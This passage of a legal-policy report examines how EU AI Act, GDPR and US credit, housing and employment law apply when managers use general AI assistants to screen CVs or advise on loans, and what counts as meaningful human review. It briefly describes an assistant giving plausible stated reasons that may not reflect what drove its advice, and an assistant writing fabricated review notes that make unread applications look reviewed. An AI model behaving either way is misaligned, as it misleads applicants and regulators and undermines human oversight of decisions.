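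This right also covers decisions that are only partly automated. Suppose the manager reads all forty CVs but rejects one applicant partly because of a low score. The applicant could probably use Article 86 once it takes effect, but not the GDPR's right to an explanation, which covers only solely automated decisions. Under Article 86, the manager would have to explain how the score affected the decision, which is harder to reconstruct than the score itself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

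### What applies to the forty CVs in December 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The EU cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

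According to Orrick, the rules will cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. An unchanged recruitment product could therefore remain exempt for years. A general assistant is less likely to, because AI companies regularly replace the underlying models. However, the Act does not settle whether every replacement counts as a substantial modification.

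Applicants probably cannot claim the right to an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. The right depends on the system being high-risk, and the Commission's draft confirms that the omnibus also postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. An applicant might still argue that the right applies now, because Article 86 is not in the chapter on high-risk systems and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026.

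Authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The rules include a duty to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The rules do not help the thirty rejected applicants because they never interacted with the assistant.

The employer has a duty to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems at work. The omnibus softened this duty, so the employer must take measures but need not guarantee that each employee reaches a particular level. For a manager who screens CVs, useful training might cover how the order in which an assistant reads them can affect its output.

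The omnibus also lets employers process special category data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. They must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. An employer could test whether names affect the assistant's scores by swapping the names on invented CVs, so it probably could not justify collecting applicants' ethnicity for that test.

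The Act's clearest existing limit on hiring is its ban on using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices apply it to job candidates too. A manager may not upload recorded interviews and ask the assistant which candidates seemed nervous, judging by their faces or voices, and human review would not make this lawful.

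Written applications are different because the Commission understands the ban to cover only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. Under its draft classification guidelines, the content of typed text is not biometric. Asking an assistant which of forty cover letters sounds most enthusiastic is therefore probably outside the ban, though it would still count as evaluating candidates once the high-risk rules apply.

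A manager in Dublin who asks an assistant to rank the forty CVs therefore does not currently breach the Act's high-risk rules. Rejecting thirty applicants without reading their CVs would still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, which the omnibus did not change.

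## US credit, housing and discrimination rules that bind people and machines alike

Most American law on lending, renting and hiring applies the same way whether a person or a program makes the decision. Besides requiring true reasons for decisions, it can require an employer to show that its selection method works, which is hard to do for an untested assistant. That requirement comes from disparate impact law, which is now in dispute. Federal agencies have been abandoning it since April 2025, but courts can still apply much of it.

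### The true reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. It also requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, that gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. A lender must send the same notice when it singles out a borrower who is up to date with payments and cuts their credit limit.

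Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague reasons. A lender may not simply tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, just because the applicant would find it odd.

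Suppose a loan officer pastes in an application from a woman who earns $4,200 a month, pays $1,900 a month on existing debts and has been in her job for eleven months. The assistant advises refusal. When the officer asks why, it lists high debt payments (45% of income), short employment and limited credit experience. All three are standard reasons for refusing credit and may be true of her, but they may not be why the assistant advised refusal.

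The assistant has no record of how it reached its advice to refuse. When asked for its reasons, it generates text that fits the conversation, including that advice, and its training text contains plenty of reasons that lenders usually give. Something else may have affected the advice, such as the applicant's name, her address or a stronger application earlier in the same chat. Asking for the reasons before the verdict doesn't solve this, because the verdict can still depend on details that the reasons leave out. Roy and colleagues found such mismatches between decisions and stated reasons in CV screening.

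The officer could test the explanation by lowering the applicant's debt payments to $1,200, or 29% of income, and running the otherwise identical prompt several times. If the assistant still advises refusal, the debt ratio was not the only reason. If changing the applicant's name changes the advice, the lender may be discriminating unlawfully, which is much more serious than an inaccurate notice.

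A lender can more easily give true reasons for a refusal if it sets the rule itself. If it refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income and uses the assistant only to calculate the ratio, the stated reason is the real one. An officer who reads the file and decides personally can also explain the decision, because under the commentary the reasons then come from the factors that officer actually reviewed. But an officer who had no view until the assistant advised refusal will struggle to give an adequate reason, since "the assistant advised it" is no more specific than "you failed our score".

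The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. Lenders should check whether the two credit circulars are still in effect before citing them, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

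The bureau has since rewritten parts of Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged, despite roughly 64,500 mostly opposing comments. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that it puts new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

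### When a score counts as a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a different notice for decisions about jobs and tenancies as well as loans. The Act applies to consumer reports, which are roughly information about a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for such decisions. A consumer reporting agency regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, usually for a fee, to supply reports to others.

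Before obtaining a report on an applicant, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. A landlord or lender may reject an applicant without this advance notice, but must then name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

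These duties apply even if only an assistant reads the report. If a landlord pastes six rental applications and their screening reports into an assistant, and turns one applicant down partly because of an eviction record the assistant found, the landlord owes that applicant a notice. Bloomberg Government's commentary *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* likewise points out that in hiring it makes no difference whether a recruiter, a rule engine or a machine learning model decides.

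*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed by two job applicants in January 2026, raises the harder question of whether an AI score is itself a consumer report. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold, which makes the Match Score product, secretly rated applicants' likelihood of success from 0 to 5 and ignored the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules on disclosure, permission and disputes. They also allege that the company scraped data on more than a billion workers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the product allegedly labelled people as "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications.

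Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. The company argues that it is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It says it makes software that employers build into their own systems, and that the software analyses information applicants themselves provided.

That defence is much stronger if the score is based only on the application, because a company that adds outside data looks more like a traditional agency compiling a file. But the Act covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it, so the applicants could win even without proving the scraping. No ruling on the motion has been reported.

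A general assistant that ranks the forty CVs is less likely to fall under the statute than Eightfold is. It works on what the manager pasted in, and the AI company does not run the service in order to supply reports on people. The statute is more likely to apply if the manager asks the assistant to search the web for each applicant and describe their character, because the assistant is then gathering and evaluating outside information, often for a subscription fee. The AI company's best answer would be that it sells a general tool and that the purpose of reporting on applicants is the manager's.

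### Tenant screening and SafeRent

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Some small landlords, such as those who live in a building with no more than four homes, are exempt from parts of it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 still forbids them to discriminate intentionally by race.

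Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. The managers turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and another voucher holder sued, arguing that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to renting but not the voucher, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

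SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing discrimination claims against it to proceed. The company settled in 2024 without admitting fault. It agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score for use on such applicants. The settlement binds only SafeRent, and no court decided whether the score was unlawful.

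A landlord could make the same mistake with a general assistant. Suppose one of the six applicants earns $1,700 a month, the rent is $2,000, and a voucher covers $1,500 of it. If the assistant divides the full rent by her income, it gets 118% and will probably rank her last, even though her own share is $500, or 29% of her income. Even if the landlord mentioned the voucher in the prompt, he or she cannot assume that the assistant weighed it correctly.

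In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department, HUD, had taken the same view in a 2013 regulation, which it proposed to withdraw in January 2026 (HUD, 2026). Kelly (2026) notes in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that liability under court precedent would survive the withdrawal. HUD has also revoked earlier guidance on the Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Landlords therefore have less official guidance on what the law requires but face the same risk of private lawsuits.

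### Disparate impact in hiring

The rule on disparate impact in employment comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass an intelligence test for jobs where neither significantly predicted performance, and these requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable without it. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

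A case has up to three steps. Suppose an employer used one prompt to screen 2,000 applicants, and the assistant shortlisted 30% of the men and 20% of the women. In the first step, a rejected woman must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. If she cannot separate the parts of the process, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice, which helps her when nobody can tell which factors the model used.

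The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. It would need evidence that the people the assistant ranked highly do the job better, which it won't have if it never tested its prompt. If it does produce that evidence, she can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt. One possibility is the same prompt with an instruction to ignore career breaks.

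A single batch of forty CVs would rarely be enough to get past the first step, but the legal risk grows as the employer reuses the prompt.

### Whether a software company can be the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

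Title VII defines "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies the employer's criteria mechanically. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) describes both holdings.

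There is a practical case for treating a software supplier as an employer's agent, since a supplier that screens for thousands of employers may be the only party able to find and correct a bias in its tool. But under ordinary agency law, an agent agrees to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control, whereas a software company sells much the same product to everybody. Courts have also read the word "agent" in Title VII as making employers liable for what their staff do, without making each supervisor personally liable. The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible, so Workday can still contest the facts.

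In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, agree. If that view prevails, the federal age claim fails even if Workday was an agent.

The latest ruling, of 22 June 2026, may matter more to AI companies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their headquarters in California, whose Supreme Court held in 2023 that people can sue an employer's business agents directly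 under the same discrimination law.

The theory would apply to the company behind a general assistant only if several conditions were met. The employer must have handed the screening over to the assistant, so that the assistant's output in effect rejected people. The assistant must have exercised some judgment, as it would in choosing the ten best applicants but not in listing everyone with a bookkeeping certificate. A court would also have to find that the AI company took on this function for the employer, which is difficult if the company forbids such use and doesn't know about the vacancy.

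The applicant would then have to trace a disparity to something the AI company controls. Workday's customers allegedly share its screening tools, whereas each manager using a general assistant writes a different prompt. Based on the forty CVs alone, the claim against the AI company looks weak. It would be far stronger against a company that sold a ready-made recruiting agent that scores applicants and moves them to the next stage.

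### The federal case against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing such claims, as it announced in its *Disparate Impact Policy Statement*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, gave fuller arguments for this policy.

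An employer worried that its hiring or promotion statistics look discriminatory has a motive to adjust them by race or sex, but doing so can be unlawful discrimination too. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated unlawfully when it discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. A manager who replaced a man on the shortlist with a woman only to raise an impact ratio above 0.8 would also violate Title VII.

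The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the rule is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It therefore sets three limits:

- selection procedures are presumed to be job related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability;
- the applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity;
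- the applicant must prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

Under the first limit, the employer with the untested prompt would almost certainly win, because ranking CVs by fit for the job is plausibly related to the job.

A group of former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They object that the government relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and on a 2026 voting rights case about deliberate use of race in drawing districts.

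The first limit is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes the employer "demonstrate" job-relatedness and so carry the burden of proof. The second has solid support, since the Supreme Court called for "robust causality" in *Inclusive Communities*. The third is doubtful. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Wards Cove* for how demanding that step should be, but Congress tied the step to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The government can reply that the passage on cost came from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices had joined that part.

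The government has a stronger argument on credit. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Act bans discriminating "on the basis of" a protected trait and lacks the phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", that the Supreme Court relied on in reading other statutes. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII but never to this Act. The opposing view rests on the Act's legislative history, on Regulation B's wording since 1977 and on lower courts that accepted or assumed it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, counts fifty years of consistent authority. The Office of Legal Counsel itself advised informally in 2018 that reading the Act to cover disparate impact was reasonable, though under a more lenient test that the Supreme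 Court has since abolished.

Both federal opinions define discrimination mainly by the decision-maker's intent, which is hard to apply when a model made the judgment. Suppose an assistant advises against a loan because of the applicant's name, and the lender doesn't know this. The Office of Legal Counsel requires the protected trait to be a "conscious factor" in the lender's decision, which it was not in this case. But the same opinion explains causation as a case where changing one input changes the outcome. Since a different name would have changed the outcome, the applicant could argue that this is plain unequal treatment. The opinion does accept that a lender who knowingly picks a proxy for race discriminates intentionally.

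Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, sees disparate impact law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law applies the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can check this by testing the tool, without anyone having to establish intent.

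### What courts and states can still enforce

An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind courts or private parties. Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can sue even if the agency declines to act. The table shows the status of disparate impact claims as of December 2026.

| Decision | Federal government's position | What an affected person can still use |
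|---|---|---|
| Hiring: race, sex, religion, national origin | Liability only where intentional discrimination is likely | Title VII and Supreme Court precedent; state law |
| Hiring: age | The Office of Legal Counsel took no position | Federal age law, though two appeals courts deny applicants this claim; state law |
| Hiring: disability | The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that the statute covers effects | An express ban on criteria that tend to screen out disabled people; state law |
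| Consumer loans | No liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | State law; a court may also reject the government's reading |
| Home loans and renting | HUD proposes to withdraw its regulation | The Fair Housing Act under the 2015 precedent; state law |

The row on disability matters to anyone screening CVs. If the assistant marks an applicant down for a two-year gap caused by illness, the applicant may have a claim however the dispute over Title VII ends.

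State law fills part of the federal gap. The new Regulation B leaves state discrimination laws unchanged, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The fair housing organisation NFHA (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment.

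In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the agency also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, in January 2027. New York City's bias audits would continue because the city's own rule defines the impact ratio.

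Employers and lenders who rely on the federal retreat also risk that it won't last. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that refuses someone credit on an assistant's advice in December 2026 could be sued over the refusal, and the reasons it gave, as late as December 2031.

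## What counts as meaningful human review

Meaningful human review means a competent person weighs the case and has the power to change the outcome. A manager who clicks "approve" thirty times may not have reviewed anything. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the British rules and California's privacy regulations, an employer's duties depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. California's SB 947 will also require a person to corroborate some dismissals, and Anthropic's usage policy calls for a qualified person to review certain uses of its models.

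### What regulators expect of the reviewer

The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, turns this standard into practical questions for employers. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making), sets out five criteria that a reviewer should apply to every decision. The EU AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule will cover recruitment and credit from December 2027.

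| What the reviewer needs | Dutch Data Protection Authority | ICO | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could make the decision without the algorithm, and broadly understands how it reaches results | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Understands the system's capacities and limitations, and can interpret its output |
| Authority | May overrule the output, and feels free to do so | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output |
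| Information | All relevant factors, including any the algorithm did not use | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Help with interpreting the output |
| Time | Enough for the decision in question, with no fixed minimum | Review before the decision takes effect | No specific rule |

A manager filling one vacancy usually has the authority to ignore a chatbot's list, since nobody will punish them for doing so. In a larger organisation, a manager may have that authority formally but be unable to use it in practice. The Dutch document gives the example of a manager who sees that a monitoring system has flagged the wrong employee but has never received instructions for correcting the error.

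Reviewer competence is harder to achieve with a general assistant. The Dutch authority says that a reviewer who lacks insight into an algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment. Nobody can tell the manager how the assistant arrived at a score of 58, so the manager can only review it properly by reading the CV.

Unlike the data protection rules, Article 14 obliges the provider to design a system that people can oversee, but does not oblige anyone to review each decision. A recruitment product could satisfy Article 14 while an employer who never opens the rejected files breaches Article 22. The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough, because system design and working conditions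 also cause the bias.

### What the courts required of Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam District Court tested these ideas in March 2021, in three judgments on cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). In one, it ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. In another, it accepted Uber's statement that employees had investigated suspected fraud before the company deactivated drivers' accounts.

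The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about Uber on 4 April 2023, finding that the company had decided to deactivate the accounts solely by automated means, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court regarded the employees' part as little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown their qualifications or what they had done in each case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling.

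The two courts reached different results mainly because the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of the review itself. An employer defending thirty rejections would therefore need more than the manager's word that they looked at everyone. Notes made at the time would help, as would a few cases where the manager didn't follow the assistant's list.

In the Ola appeal, decided the same day, the drivers also asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court treated such outputs as automated decisions themselves. The ruling came eight months before SCHUFA and supports the same conclusion.

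In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that low customer ratings alone could lead to permanent deactivation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, nobody reviewed the deactivations between 2018 and 2022, so the case gives little guidance on how much review is enough, though the size of the fine shows how seriously a regulator can take Article 22.

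Employers will soon face more questions about human review. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

### Three ways to review forty CVs

The best evidence on what employers do is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than thirty employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, because managers seldom looked at candidates with low scores. The employers volunteered, so others may well do worse.

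Suppose the manager approves the assistant's thirty rejections in two minutes, or four seconds each. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could open every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores. Four seconds allows only a similar glance. But if the manager had read all forty CVs the day before and formed a view of each, two minutes would be enough to confirm the list. A regulator should therefore look at the total attention each applicant received, not at how long the final approval took.

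Suppose the manager carefully reviews the ten candidates the assistant favoured and ignores the rest. The ICO says that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly", so the thirty rejections are still automated. Checking a sample of the rejections isn't enough either. If the manager reads three of the thirty rejected CVs and agrees with the assistant each time, the other twenty-seven applicants have had no review.

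Britain has an exception for simple filters. The ICO's *Key findings* says that software makes no "decision" when it rejects an applicant who answers "no" to a fixed question, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, because it only enforces a rule that a person has set. The manager could use such a question to reduce the number of applications. The exception probably doesn't cover an assistant that reads a CV and judges whether six months of helping with wages counts as payroll experience, because that requires evaluation. In the EU, the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, so even a rejection based on a fixed question is more likely to count as one.

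In the third case, the manager reads all forty CVs, chooses ten people, and only then looks at the scores. This goes further than the ICO demands. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful review, a recruiter sees a tool's ranking from the start but goes through every candidate's scores and answers, can consult the CVs, and makes the final decision on each person. Reading the CVs first is still better evidence of independent judgment, because the manager's original list shows what they thought before the assistant could influence them.

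If the manager then replaces some of the ten with people the assistant scored higher, it is hard to tell whether the manager reread the CVs or deferred to the scores. The same difficulty arises under New York City's law. A short written reason for each change would help.

An employer can review forty CVs this way, but not always more. The ICO describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them would take 833 hours. In Britain, that company can instead let software decide and provide the legal safeguards. Pretending to review would be worse for applicants than openly automating, because an employer that treats its decisions as human-made won't tell applicants how to challenge an automated one.

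### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool

All of this assumes that a reviewer with the time and authority will catch the machine's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) tested that assumption in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen candidates for sixteen occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The candidates had comparable CVs, with names and memberships that suggested they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that the researchers had biased towards one group.

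Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Guey and colleagues cite this result as a warning to HR departments. In some conditions the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor or unimportant, which is a problem for a law that relies on making reviewers aware of automation bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening raised the chance of choosing candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by a modest 13%.

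A legally important limit of the study is that the candidates were about equally good. Participants therefore lost nothing by following the AI, and from their perspective it was reasonable to use it to break a tie. The experiment shows that review won't remove a bias that operates among similar candidates, and shortlisting usually means choosing among similar candidates. It doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on the system's advice.

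Professional recruiters can also rely too much on AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 of them to assess 44 CVs each, close to the number in the running example. Some received AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort and accepted its recommendations more often. If that holds for general assistants, reviewers will become less careful as the models improve, and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

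Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. The Dutch document warns of "algorithmic aversion", in which reviewers dismiss advice that is more accurate than their own judgment. A reviewer who rejects good advice at random has the authority to change outcomes and often does, but this doesn't help applicants.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and used evidence like this to argue that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. In Green's view, requiring human oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the supplier blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate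 and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification to public scrutiny.

Some organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation also warned that a reviewer can lend legitimacy to a system while making it less accountable, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to an employer that buys a screening tool and appoints someone just to approve its results.

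One reply is that review fails because employers organise it badly, which they can fix. The Dutch authority's final guidance, of July 2025, calls for manageable workloads, training and monitoring of how often reviewers overrule the system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Such monitoring at least produces a number that someone can check.

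The override rate for a single vacancy is weak evidence of whether a manager reviewed the rejections properly. Suppose 5% of an assistant's rejections are wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that a batch of thirty rejections contains no errors is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%, so a manager who changes nothing in one batch may have reviewed it well. Ten such batches would contain fifteen errors on average, so a manager who changes nothing in any of them is almost certainly not checking.

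Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023). He accepts that overseers are unreliable and concludes that institutions should be designed with that in mind, much as democracies design checks on officials. He also distinguishes oversight that corrects a machine's decision from oversight that is part of making the decision. Green's evidence is strongest against the corrective kind. A manager who reads forty CVs and then consults the assistant is making the decision, and would make it even without the assistant.

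A third reply is that people notice facts the system was never given. The Dutch document gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as underperforming because he clocked in late, when he had been at the dentist. Green can accept this, but it only justifies review by someone who has access to such facts. A manager who sees the same forty CVs as the assistant often knows nothing more about the applicants.

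Green's proposal is right for a tool that an employer means to use repeatedly. Before relying on review, the employer should plant some known errors in the assistant's output and count how many the reviewers find. Few employers would do this for one vacancy, because reading the CVs takes less work than proving that a shortcut is safe.

### What an assistant can do about review

A general assistant cannot observe whether a review took place. If the manager types "I've read all forty", the assistant cannot check. It does control the form of its answer, which affects how easily the manager can disagree.

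The best-supported option is to get the manager's own judgment first. The Dutch document suggests having reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs, such as making people wait for the advice, on 199 people deciding how to cut carbohydrates from meals. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they were shown an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs least, which gives AI companies a commercial reason not to use them.

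An assistant can also list the evidence relevant to each of the manager's criteria without giving a verdict. For the payroll requirement, it might quote the line "ran monthly payroll for 60 staff, 2019–2022" from one CV and report that another doesn't mention payroll. Research on explanations supports this only in part. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in experiments with mazes that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easier to check. A quotation is easy to check against the CV, so it should reduce overreliance too. But unless the manager reads the whole CV, they won't notice what the assistant failed to quote.

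Kim and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty on medical questions, giving 404 people answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. In CV screening, a specific doubt is likely to be more useful than a general one. If the assistant writes "It's unclear from the CV whether this job included payroll", the manager can look it up or ask the applicant. A figure like "70% confident" may mean nothing, since nobody has checked the assistant's confidence against how well people did the job.

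Leaving out the overall score could plausibly help, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Dutch document gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership but begins to doubt that impression because an algorithm has scored the candidate 9 for leadership from a cover letter. A number looks more precise than a hunch, even when it is based on less evidence. The authority suggests giving reasons without a score, but warns that changing the presentation could change the decision, which is a reason to test the idea on CVs before relying on it.

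Showing reviewers the rejected applicants is also only a plausible remedy, but it addresses the exact failure that the ICO found. The Dutch authority recommends adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select to the cases that reviewers see. With forty CVs, the assistant could go further and present all of them in random order, with the best evidence for each. A manager would then come across a strong applicant whom the ranking had placed thirty-fourth, but could still scroll past them.

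An assistant can also make a review look more thorough than it was. The ICO wants employers to keep a record of how a person took part in each decision. A manager who has read none of the CVs could have the assistant write thirty review notes within a minute, each mentioning a real detail from the candidate's CV. Those notes would resemble the evidence that Uber failed to produce, but would be what the EU guidelines call fabricated human involvement.

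## The rules AI companies set for the use of their assistants

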